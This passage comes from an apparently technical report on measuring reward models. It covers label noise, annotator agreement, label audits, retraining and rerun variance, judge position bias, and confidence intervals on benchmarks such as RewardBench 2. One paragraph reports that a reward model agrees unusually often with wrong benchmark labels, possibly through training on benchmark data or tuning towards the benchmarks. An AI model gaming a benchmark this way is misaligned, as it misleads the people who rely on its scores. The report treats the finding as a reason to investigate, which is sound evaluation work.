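Dorner and Hardt count only the cost of labels. At a label error rate of 15%, collecting three labels per pair is cheaper overall than collecting one if writing a prompt and collecting two responses costs more than about 2.5 times as much as a label. The threshold is lower for an evaluator who labels only the pairs on which two reward models disagree. If the models disagree on 20% of pairs, the evaluator needs five pairs on average to find one to label, so three labels are cheaper once a pair costs more than about half as much as a label.

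Sometimes no new pairs are available, but collecting more labels for each existing pair can still help. If raters err 15% of the time, a benchmark of 1,000 pairs with one label each is about as informative as 490 error-free pairs. With three labels per pair, the equivalent rises to about 770, and with five, to about 900.

Several labels per pair also help uncover systematic errors, such as one rater's habit of always choosing the longer response. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) use overlapping labels to estimate how often each annotator mistakes one label for another. They then give each answer partial credit based on the probability that it is right, instead of using the majority vote. They report that this produces more stable rankings than majority voting when annotators differ in reliability.

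Researchers who study subjective ratings recommend far more raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two models using ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness. For plain accuracy, the smallest budget that reached significance used one rater per item for a set of toxic comments, 40 for a set of chatbot conversations and 100 for a set of offensive texts.

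These results conflict with Dorner and Hardt's less than they seem to. Each model in the simulations gives as many responses per item as the human raters do, so extra responses reduce the noise in the models' answers as well as in the labels. A reward model that outputs numbers gives only one answer to each comparison, so extra responses do not reduce its noise. Many raters are more useful when the test measures whether a reward model can predict what share of people would prefer each response, because one or two labels per pair give very little information about that share.

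Pandita and colleagues also found that labels from the same person give less information than labels from different people. The toxic comments came in batches of 20, each rated by one group. A significant difference in accuracy required 2,500 ratings when the analysis accounted for these groups, up from 500 when it did not. This is another reason, besides the rater term in the variance equation, to spread the pairs over many raters.

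### Estimating the error rate from agreement

An evaluator rarely knows ε, but can ask two people to label the same pairs and see how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who guessed would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two people each mark 90% of responses as safe. They would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

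In preference tests, the order of the two responses is usually random, so each rater picks the first response about half the time and chance agreement is 50%. If one response really is better and two raters err independently at rate ε, they agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), and kappa becomes

κ = 1 − 4ε(1 − ε) = (1 − 2ε)²

A test with single labels therefore needs 1/κ times as many comparisons as one with error-free labels. Two raters who each err on 15% of pairs agree on 74.5% of them, which gives a kappa of 0.49 and the factor of 2.04 found above. Having a second person label about 200 pairs would estimate this kappa to within about 0.12, so an evaluator can keep single labels on the rest of the test.

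Agreement varies widely between tasks. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists public datasets with kappas from 0.09 to 0.94. In a preference test, a kappa of 0.09 would require 11 times as many comparisons, while 0.94 would require only 6% more. But kappa doesn't measure errors that the raters share. Two people who always choose the longer response have a kappa of 1, no matter how often the shorter one is better.

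### Mistakes and differences in taste

The calculations above treat every disagreement as a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; first version 2024) examined whether this is true of the data developers use to train reward models. They obtained the individual annotations for two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair). Leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, annotators favoured different responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

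The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively, and prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation to 20% and 22%. Factual errors and broken outputs contributed to only 14% and 24%. In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long, so an annotator who prefers the shorter one has not made a mistake. Classifying the causes also takes judgement, and the researchers' own agreement on them had a kappa of just under 0.6.

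The kappas between annotators were 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Their reciprocals would suggest that tests with such labels need 3.7 and 2.6 times as many comparisons. These figures are only rough, because the kappas count near-agreement on a graded scale as partial agreement and the formula assumes that each pair has a right answer.

When people's tastes differ, an evaluator has to decide whether accuracy means how often a reward model sides with most people or how often it sides with a randomly chosen person. Suppose reward models A and B disagree on 16 pairs. On ten of them, A chooses the response that 60% of people prefer. On the other six, B chooses the response that 90% prefer. With majority labels, A wins by ten to six. With one label per pair from randomly chosen people, B wins by 9.4 to 6.6 on average. Adding pairs would make both results more certain but wouldn't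 make them agree.

This example is also an exception to Dorner and Hardt's theorem. They define the right label as the one that a majority of all possible raters would choose. Single labels can then favour the worse reward model if the better model gets most of the disputed pairs right.

Benchmark makers can instead drop disputed pairs, as the original release of HelpSteer2 did with its most disputed samples. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the test no longer covers cases where users want different things. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models tend to score one response well above the other on disputed pairs, by about as much as they do when annotators agree. A test without disputed pairs could not detect this overconfidence.

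Later work has tried to separate annotators' mistakes from differences in taste using only the labels. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical model that can assume either one correct label per item or a different one for each annotator, and a method for checking which assumption fits the data better. They tested it on judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, a task with clearer answers than most preference tests.

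### What label audits have found

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They asked a language model to predict the annotator's choice on each test pair, first with no example and then after seeing a similar pair with its label. Of the 8,552 pairs, they flagged the 450 where the examples had the most unusual effect on the prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was clearly wrong.

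Gemini found 191 wrong labels among the flagged pairs and their neighbours. In one mislabelled pair, a user who had been drinking asked whether it was safe to drive. The annotator preferred a response that suggested trying to drive as a test over one that offered to call an Uber.

When the team repeated the exercise with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, at least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The three gave the same verdict on 48% of the pairs they examined. Given how often each model reported an error, that implies an average kappa of about 0.2, roughly as low as the agreement between human annotators on preferences.

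Gemini's verdicts on randomly chosen pairs are more useful for planning a test than its verdicts on flagged pairs, which are unusual by design. It marked the label wrong on 18.4% of random pairs, compared with 31.5% of flagged ones. An error rate of 18.4% would multiply the number of comparisons needed by 2.5. If only a fifth of those errors were real, in line with the 38 out of 191 that all three models confirmed, the rate would be below 4% and the factor about 1.2. The factor for HH-RLHF therefore depends heavily on how strictly the evaluator defines an error.

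Song and colleagues also checked whether correcting the test changed how models ranked. They trained the same model on four versions of the training data, then scored all four on the original test and on a corrected one, with 142 labels reversed and the other 49 errors removed. The order of the four models stayed the same, and the gap between best and worst widened from 0.51 to 0.59 points. The correction affected only about 2% of the test, and most versions had only one training run.

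#### An audit based on the models' answers

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in four preference benchmarks and three sets of factual multiple-choice questions. They collected answers from 114 models, six of them reward models. Stronger models match the label of a sound item more often than weaker models do, so a label that they match less often may be wrong.

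To measure this, the researchers used a formula from educational testing. The probability that a model with ability θ matches the label on an item is

P = L + (U − L) × σ(s(θ − b))

where b is the item's difficulty and s determines how sharply the probability changes with ability. L is the probability for a very weak model, and U is the probability for a very strong one. After estimating the models' abilities, Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with U fixed at 1 and once with U fixed at 0. They flagged the item if the second version fitted the answers better. This happened for 874 of 19,164 items, nearly all of them in preference benchmarks.

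| Benchmark | Items analysed | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 (6.5%) |
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 (4.0%) |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 (10.1%) |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 (8.7%) |
| Three factual question sets | 6,322 | 32 (0.5%) |

GPT-5.4 then judged the labels after reading other models' arguments for and against them. It classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. But 3% of the 18,290 unflagged items is about 550, so the flagging method probably missed a large share of the doubtful labels.

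The audit also relies on strong models both to flag items and to check them. If those models make the same mistake, a correct label will look wrong. The audit flagged six items from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that experts had validated, and Land and Bikel treat those six as false alarms.

Many of the errors came from the rules benchmark makers used to produce labels. In the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, which compares a very short correct response with a long, formatted response containing an error, 32% of the items were flagged. For one programming request, the response labelled as better only restated the task in a single sentence, while the other contained a working program. Reward models that appear to prefer style in this section may therefore sometimes be scoring the better response higher.

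Other errors passed from one benchmark to the next. MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, turned a calculus problem with the answer 209.1 metres into a multiple-choice question and marked 198.7 as correct. JudgeBench reuses that answer, so it counts a response giving 198.7 as better than one giving 202.7, although both are wrong. RM-Bench can repeat a single error in all nine comparisons on a prompt, and such correlated errors add more noise to a ranking than the formula for independent errors predicts.

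### Errors that reward models share with the labels

Random errors shrink the gap between two reward models but leave the better one ahead. That is no longer guaranteed if the label errors favour one of the models. Dorner and Hardt derive a formula for this case. Let w_A be the share of pairs that only model A gets right, and ε_A the label error rate on those pairs, with w_B and ε_B defined in the same way for model B. The expected gap is

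measured gap = (1 − 2ε_A) × w_A − (1 − 2ε_B) × w_B

In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, A alone was right on 110 and B alone on 90. If 15% of the labels in each of these groups are wrong, A's expected lead falls from 2.0 points to 1.4. But if the labeller shares some of B's weaknesses, labels might be wrong on 25% of the pairs that only A gets right and on only 5% of those that only B gets right. The average error rate on the disagreements is then 16%, almost the same as before, yet B appears to lead by 2.6 points. With 10,000 comparisons, this false lead would usually be highly significant.

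Adding annotators may not correct a wrong label. Chew and colleagues attribute label error to three sources: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting habits and momentary slips. Averaging over many annotators reduces the last two but not the first, which affects everyone who labels the item. If a confident but false answer misleads most annotators, the majority label will usually be wrong too, and a reward model that prefers the same kind of answer will be wrongly credited for it on every new sample. Bonagiri and colleagues' method has the same limitation because it infers the correct label from the annotators' combined answers, so it can infer the wrong label when they share an error.

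Language models are a likely source of shared errors because developers use them both to label benchmarks and to produce training data for reward models. RewardBench 2's factuality section keeps only responses on which two language models agreed, which removes many of the mistakes that only one of them makes but leaves those they share. Using language models to correct human labels carries a similar risk. In the HH-RLHF audit, three other language models rejected the human label on 73 to 83% of the errors that Gemini had confirmed. This agreement lends some support to Gemini's judgments, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that part of it may reflect assumptions that language models share.

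Land and Bikel found one reward model whose score appears to benefit from wrong labels. If label errors were random, an accurate reward model would seldom agree with them. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a high scorer on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit identified as wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public sources, which may have included benchmark items or data with the same errors. They may also have tuned it towards the benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not inspect the training data, and a model can also match a benchmark's labelling patterns by coincidence, so they regard the result as a reason to investigate.

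If the 40-point difference held across the 139 flagged items in RewardBench 2, it would add about four points to the model's accuracy on the audited items. Eight of the leading models on that benchmark are within 1.4 points of one another, so a four-point advantage could move a model past all of them.

To check for this problem without relabelling the whole test, an evaluator can have experts re-examine a random sample of the pairs on which the two reward models disagree, then compare the label error rates on each model's wins. In the example with 110 and 90 wins, A's lead would disappear if the labels were wrong on 5% of the pairs that only B gets right and just over 13% of those that only A gets right.

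## How much results change when a reward model is retrained or run again

Even with correct labels and plenty of comparisons, results still vary somewhat because of the reward model itself. Training the model again can change its results, which matters when comparing training recipes but not when choosing among released models. A generative reward model can also change its verdicts from one run to the next, which matters in both cases.

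### Training the same reward model again

Training runs with identical data and settings still differ in their random seed, which typically determines the starting values of new weights and the order of the training data. In an early study of how much this matters, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the T5 language model with five different seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five more seeds, which gave them 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: rating summaries of Reddit posts, rating a chat assistant's helpfulness, and checking summaries for factual consistency.

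On new examples similar to the training data, the 25 models scored almost the same. At the largest size, their accuracy on helpfulness averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Across all tasks and sizes, the standard deviation ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 points.

The models agreed much less on responses sampled from a policy. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, on both the Reddit and helpfulness tasks and at every model size. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more. On the Reddit task, disagreement also grew as reinforcement learning changed the policy, especially when the penalty for changing it was weak. The 25 models would have scored nearly the same on an accuracy test, although they could have led to quite different policies. T5 is small and old by current standards,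 so the exact figures may not apply to newer reward models.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and used each to score RewardBench responses on a scale from 1 to 20. For every pair, they calculated how much the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's varied across the ten models.

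| RewardBench section | Mean variance of the lead | Median variance |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Safety | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Chat-Hard | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Variances of 2.37 and 0.09 correspond to standard deviations of about 1.5 and 0.3 points on the scale. The variances alone don't prove Banerjee and colleagues' conclusion that the models' preferences are much more consistent on reasoning, because consistency also depends on how far the chosen response leads on average. A standard deviation of 1.5 will almost never reverse the order if the average lead is five points, while one of 0.3 will often reverse it if the lead is only 0.1. The figures therefore show that retraining changes the scores, but not how much it changes accuracy.

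*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward models that all start from the same language model, Gemma-2B-it. Such an ensemble leaves out differences between pretraining runs, which caused more disagreement than fine-tuning seeds did in Eisenstein's study. Those differences matter to a developer who plans to apply a published recipe to another base model.

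Recent studies of other kinds of training also found that results varied between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and found about twice as much variation as the usual error bar implies. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reinforcement-learning objectives, with three runs each, on how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. One objective gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the other gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. With only one run of each, either objective could have looked better.

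By contrast, *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains a reward model for image editing, found stable gains over three reinforcement-learning runs. The gains averaged 0.95 on one benchmark and 0.48 on another, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.04. All three runs used the same reward model, so these standard deviations don't include variation from retraining it.

### How many training runs a comparison of recipes needs

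Suppose that retraining changes a reward model's true accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the figure for Eisenstein's largest helpfulness models. This may be somewhat too high, because part of the observed spread comes from the limited number of test examples. If a researcher trains one model with each of two recipes, and the two models disagree on 20% of comparisons, the variance of the measured gap is

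0.20 / n + 2 × 0.006²

The first term shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows, but the second doesn't. With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on the gap between the recipes is ±3.2 points. With 10,000 it is ±1.9 points, and with an unlimited number it would still be ±1.7. Beyond about 2,800 comparisons, the choice of seeds contributes more error than the choice of comparisons.

More training runs reduce the second term. With five runs of each recipe and unlimited comparisons, the margin falls to about ±0.7 points. Detecting a one-point gap between recipes with 80% power takes about seven runs of each, and a half-point gap takes about 24. Three runs are enough to reveal a large problem, as in *Why2Speak*, but too few to estimate the spread well. The 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs goes from about half to six times the estimate.

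Reporting only the best of several training runs can also make a recipe look better than it is. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.6 points and a developer trains five reward models, the highest test score will be about 0.7 points above the recipe's average. Part of that advantage may be real, and people who download the released model will benefit from it, but someone who repeats the recipe once should expect only the average score.

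### Verdicts that change from run to run

A generative reward model usually writes its verdict by sampling words at random from the likely continuations, and the temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to judge the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each at a temperature of 1, the default. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair.

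The share of verdicts that differed from the most common one varied widely between pairs. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of the pairs got the same verdict all 50 times. But the share was above 20% on eight pairs for each judge, and it reached 56% on one pair. It could exceed half because the judges could also declare a tie. Yagubyan chose pairs of responses that were similar in quality, so these rates are probably higher than on an ordinary test. The order of the responses also changed at random between runs, so the rates include the effect of order.

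At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most likely next word, so in principle it should repeat itself exactly. In Yagubyan's test, the rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari (2026) studied the remaining variation on a much larger scale in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, running four judges at temperature zero on one cloud platform and having each repeat the same judgements ten times. One likely cause is that a busy server groups requests together in different ways, which changes the rounding in its calculations, but the study did not isolate the cause.

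Ayyagari defines the flip rate as the chance that two runs disagree, which gives higher figures than Yagubyan's definition. If a judge prefers the same response in 90% of runs, 10% of its verdicts are in the minority, but two runs disagree 18% of the time. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, the flip rate was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini gave the same verdict in every run on 87.5% of the comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The platform may have reused some stored answers, so the true rates could be higher.

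These judges were ranking language models, but a reward model evaluation ranks the judges themselves, so it matters how much a judge's accuracy changes between runs. If every flip turns a right verdict into a wrong one or the reverse, a judge with a 5% flip rate has an accuracy on 1,000 comparisons with a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.5 points. At Haiku's flip rate, the standard deviation would be less than 0.1 points. A rerun could therefore reorder noisy judges that are half a point apart, but would rarely reorder very stable judges with the same gap.

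### Consistent verdicts that depend on position or wording

A judge can give the same verdict on every run and still base it on something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges and reran most of them three to five times at temperature zero. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest test-retest agreement, at 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs. But they also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. Swapping the order of the responses changed Qwen's verdict on 18.9% of pairs and Gemini's on 12.2%.

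On JudgeBench, which has harder pairs with objectively correct answers, Qwen's verdict changed on 36.7% of pairs depending on which response came first. The average across judges was 17.3%, compared with 9.9% on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 2% of their verdicts.

Position bias can distort an accuracy test. If the better response always came first, a judge that always chose the first response would score 100%. Randomizing the order prevents this but adds noise. Suppose a judge's verdict depends on the order for 18.9% of the pairs. The random order then determines whether the judge gets each of those pairs right, which gives its accuracy on 1,000 comparisons a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Repeating the test in the same order would not reveal this error. Running each pair once in each order removes it, because the judge is then right in exactly one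 of the two orders for each of those pairs.

Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. When Yagubyan used a second set of instructions with the same meaning, the judge's most common verdict changed in five of 20 cases. Some of those changes may have been chance, since the most common verdict can change even with the same wording when the judge's verdicts are almost evenly split.

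Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, developed a way to separate the effect of rewording the instructions from the noise between identical runs. In one experiment, they gave judges 40 pairs with 48 versions of the instructions, in both orders, and ran each combination four times. They measure the noise from disagreement between identical runs and subtract it from the differences between wordings. In one comparison, Qwen3.6 looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 before this correction and less sensitive after it.

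Lowering the temperature made the judges more repeatable but more dependent on the wording. For Qwen3.6, the chance that two identical runs disagreed fell from 35% at a temperature of 1 to 0.6% at zero. The part of the disagreement due to wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points, and the part due to order rose from 5.5 to 17.8. The increase for wording appeared again on 320 new items.

Suppose a judge chooses response A 60% of the time with one set of instructions and 40% of the time with another. At temperature zero, it could choose A every time with the first set and never with the second. An evaluator who reruns only one set at temperature zero could see the same choice every time and greatly overestimate how reliable the judge is.

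Greater consistency also doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. When Feng and colleagues let Gemma 4 reason before judging 32 items from RewardBench 2, the chance that two identical runs disagreed rose from 1.3% to 9.3%, but the verdicts were closer to the correct labels on average.

Even the treatment of ties can affect the result. When Feng and colleagues combined four of Qwen's verdicts, two in each order, lowering the temperature raised the share of two-against-two ties from 19% to 39%. The lower temperature appeared to reduce accuracy by 1.9 points if ties counted as no decision, but to increase it by 8.0 points if a coin toss settled them. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant, although neither change was significant on its own.

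### When reruns are worth the cost

Rerunning a comparison reduces only verdict noise. It doesn't make the sample of prompts more representative, correct a wrong label or change a judge's consistent mistakes. To see how much it helps, suppose two generative reward models disagree on a share d of comparisons when each runs once, and have flip rates f_A and f_B. If their random errors are independent, verdict noise contributes (f_A + f_B) / 2 to d. With m runs of each comparison, the variance of the measured gap Δ is

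Var(gap) = (d − v − Δ² + v / m) / n, where v = (f_A + f_B) / 2

Suppose both models have a flip rate of 5%, so v is also 5%. The table shows how many comparisons are needed to detect a one-point gap with 80% power, for an ordinary pair of models and for a pair that rarely disagrees.

| Runs per comparison | Models disagree on 20% | Models disagree on 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,700 | 5,100 |
| 2 | 13,700 | 3,100 |
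| 5 | 12,600 | 2,000 |
| Unlimited | 11,800 | 1,200 |

For the ordinary pair, a second run doubles the model calls per comparison but reduces the number of comparisons needed by only an eighth. Using the extra calls for new comparisons instead would halve the variance. For the similar pair, verdict noise accounts for most of the disagreement, so a second run cuts the number of comparisons needed by almost 40%. Even so, the total number of calls per model rises from 5,100 to about 6,300.

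New comparisons would always be the better choice if model calls were the only cost, but they also need prompts, responses and labels. Running every comparison a second time is cheaper overall when collecting and labelling a new comparison costs more than 2(d − v) / v times as much as running both models on it once. This threshold is 6 for the ordinary pair and 0.6 for the similar pair. Reruns make sense when human labels are expensive and the models are cheap to run, or when no new comparisons are available.

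In Ayyagari's data, the choice of prompts also usually seems to matter more than reruns. With Gemini as the judge, resampling the Arena-Hard prompts left the order uncertain for six of the nine pairs of language models adjacent in the ranking. Resampling only the runs left three pairs uncertain, and resampling both left six, so removing all the noise in the judge's verdicts would not have settled any more of the ranking. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, this noise added at most one uncertain pair to those uncertain because of the prompts.

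Tests of written answers often show the opposite pattern. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of models and settings and found that variation between repeated answers usually exceeded variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference between typical models from eight points to between two and four. This is probably because chance can affect a long solution more than a choice between two finished responses. Generative reward models that reason at length may fall in between, as the increase in Gemma's verdict noise suggests.

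An evaluator also has to decide how to combine the runs. Averaging the accuracy of separate runs gives a more precise estimate of how well the judge does when it runs once. Taking a majority vote instead measures how well several runs do together. With three runs, a majority vote raises accuracy from 60% to 65% on a pair the judge gets right 60% of the time, but lowers it from 40% to 35% on a pair it gets right 40% of the time. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 to test a judge that averages several scores for each response and chooses the response with the highest average. This test suits a developer who will also average several scores during training, but not one who can run the judge only once.

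Yagubyan found that a judge had to be run 11 times, on average, for the majority vote to match its 50-run verdict 95% of the time. This measures how many runs it takes to find the judge's usual answer, which may still be wrong.

### The same reward model on different software

Results can change with the software settings even for reward models that output numbers instead of sampling words. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who ran the RewardBench software on another preference dataset, UltraFeedback. The same reward model scored 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% when the software processed one, two and three examples at a time.

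The RewardBench team found several causes. Some software cut off the end of long responses, including the marker where the reward model was supposed to produce its score. The user had also applied the wrong chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. With the right template and safer settings, the model's accuracy varied only between 45.2% and 46.1% across four batch sizes. A stronger reward model's accuracy still varied between 76.4% and 77.6%, a difference of 11 comparisons out of 985. According to Interconnects, an error of 1–3% is unavoidable for most accuracy results.

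Models that give the two responses similar scores are probably the most sensitive to these settings, because a small numerical change could reverse a lead like the 0.01 points in the Schrödinger's cat example. Using the same settings for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because a setting can affect one model more than another. Anyone comparing two reward models a point apart should therefore run both with each developer's recommended template, then check whether their order changes with the batch size.

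## What published reward model benchmarks can support

Published reward model benchmarks differ in the number of prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the source of the labels. The table compares seven of them, including two not described earlier in this report. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses real user requests from 37 scenarios about helpfulness and 12 about harmlessness, with responses from 14 language models graded by GPT-4. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model adapts to what a user asks for. Zhou and Li had language models answer each request in four styles, then rewrote the request four times so that each answer was the best fit for one version. They also paraphrased each version twice, so each original request has 12 prompts that share the same four responses.

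| Benchmark | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Source of labels | Reward models tested | Intervals on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 2 | Existing preference sets and constructed pairs, with checks by hand | Open leaderboard | None on the leaderboard |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 4 (more for ties) | Language models, automatic checks and people, depending on the domain | Over 100 | None |
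| PPE, human votes | 16,038 | 2 | One vote per pair from website visitors | 14, plus language model judges | None |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 | 32 | Automatic checks | 14, plus language model judges | None |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | 6 | Annotators, unit tests and known answers | Nearly 40 | None |
| RMB | 3,197 | Several (over 18,000 pairs in total) | GPT-4 | 19 | None |
| Personalized RewardBench | 2,830 | 2 | Construction of the pair, checked by people | 22 | For six models |
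| RMGAP | 13,164 (1,097 requests) | 4 | Construction of the prompt, checked by language models and partly by people | 24 set-ups | None |

RMGAP's 13,164 prompts are not fully independent, because there are 12 for each request. If they were all independent, an accuracy of 49% would have a margin of error of about ±0.9 points. If a model always got all 12 prompts for a request right or all 12 wrong, the margin would be ±3.0 points. The true margin lies between the two. Label quality also affects how many comparisons a benchmark needs. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge 200 pairs, the human judges agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. By the agreement formula given earlier, RMB would need nearly twice as many comparisons as a test with perfect labels.

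### The margin of error on a RewardBench 2 score

RewardBench 2 has six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether a response answers the question asked) and ties (questions with several equally good answers). Outside the ties domain, a reward model passes a prompt only if it scores the one right response above all three wrong ones.

Requiring a model to get all three comparisons on a prompt right widens the gaps between models' scores. Suppose two reward models choose correctly on 90% and 92% of pairs. If the three comparisons were independent, the models would pass 73% and 78% of prompts. The gap would be 2.5 times as large, but the standard error only 1.5 times as large. Comparisons that share a response are correlated, so the benefit is smaller in practice. In RMGAP, one leading reward model was right on 70.0% of pairs and 49.2% of sets of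 four responses, whereas independence would imply 34% of sets.

The final score weights the domains equally. They contain separate samples of prompts, so the variances of their scores add up, and averaging over six domains divides the total by 36:

SE(final score) = (1/6) × √(Σ a_d(1 − a_d) / n_d)

a_d is the accuracy in domain d, and n_d is the number of prompts in that domain. The table applies the formula to PGRM, which scored 80.0 in Malik and colleagues' published results. The formula is only approximate for ties, because the ties score also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

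| Domain | Prompts | PGRM's score | Standard error | Share of the final score's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 94.2 | 1.1 | 3% |
| Factuality | 475 | 79.4 | 1.9 | 8% |
| Safety | 450 | 92.9 | 1.2 | 4% |
| Mathematics | 183 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 50.6 | 4.0 | 37% |
| Ties | 102 | 88.9 | 3.1 | 23% |

The standard error of the final score is 1.08 points, which gives a 95% margin of ±2.1. The three smallest domains contain 24% of the prompts but produce 86% of the variance. Adding 495 focus prompts would reduce the standard error only to 1.07, while adding 495 instruction-following prompts would reduce it to 0.91. Splitting the existing 1,865 prompts evenly across the six domains would have reduced it to 0.86.

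RM-Bench has a similar imbalance because it averages four domains equally. Its 129 chat prompts are a tenth of the total but contribute about half the variance in the leading model's score. Liu and colleagues report 70.1% for that model and 70.0% for the second. The standard error of the leading score is between 0.5 and 1.4 points, depending on how strongly the nine comparisons on each prompt are correlated.

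### Neighbours on the leaderboard

Comparing two models requires the standard error of the gap between them. For an average of six domains, the paired formula becomes

Var(gap) = (1/36) × Σ (d_d − Δ_d²) / n_d

where Δ_d is the gap in domain d and d_d is the share of its prompts that exactly one of the two models gets right. (With four responses, two models can make different choices and both be wrong, so the share of different choices no longer works here.) The published scores give Δ_d but not d_d. However, d_d can't be smaller than the gap itself, and this sets a minimum for the standard error without any assumption about how the models' errors overlap.

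PGRM and Gemini 2.5 Pro are half a point apart. The standard error of that difference is at least 0.83 points, and it would be 1.55 if the two models' errors were unrelated. Either way, the data cannot show which model is better. Detecting a true half-point gap with 80% power would take at least 20 times as many prompts in every domain, or about 38,000 in total.

Despite the small overall gap, the two models also differ widely in some domains. Gemini leads by 15.8 points in mathematics and 11.3 in instruction following, while PGRM leads by 13.7 in focus. If every prompt had equal weight, PGRM would be ahead by 3.7 points overall. Both weightings are valid, but scores in the domain that matters for the intended use are a better guide for choosing between these two models.

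Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the second-ranked model by 2.05 points, the widest gap between adjacent models in the top 21. Hossain and colleagues found average error correlations of 0.20 to 0.56 among groups of language models judging RewardBench 2 pairs. The standard error of the lead would be 1.35 points at a correlation of 0.20 and 1.0 points at 0.56, so the lead would be barely significant at the higher correlation and not significant at the lower. The other 19 gaps average half a point.

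The same arithmetic applies to claims of improvement. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on specially selected pairs and report that its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose by 3.1 points. But the plain average of the six domain scores they list rises by only 1.2 points, from 56.8 to 58.0. That gain is within the margin of error unless the two versions make almost all the same mistakes. If every prompt is weighted equally, accuracy falls slightly, from 60.8% to 60.2%.

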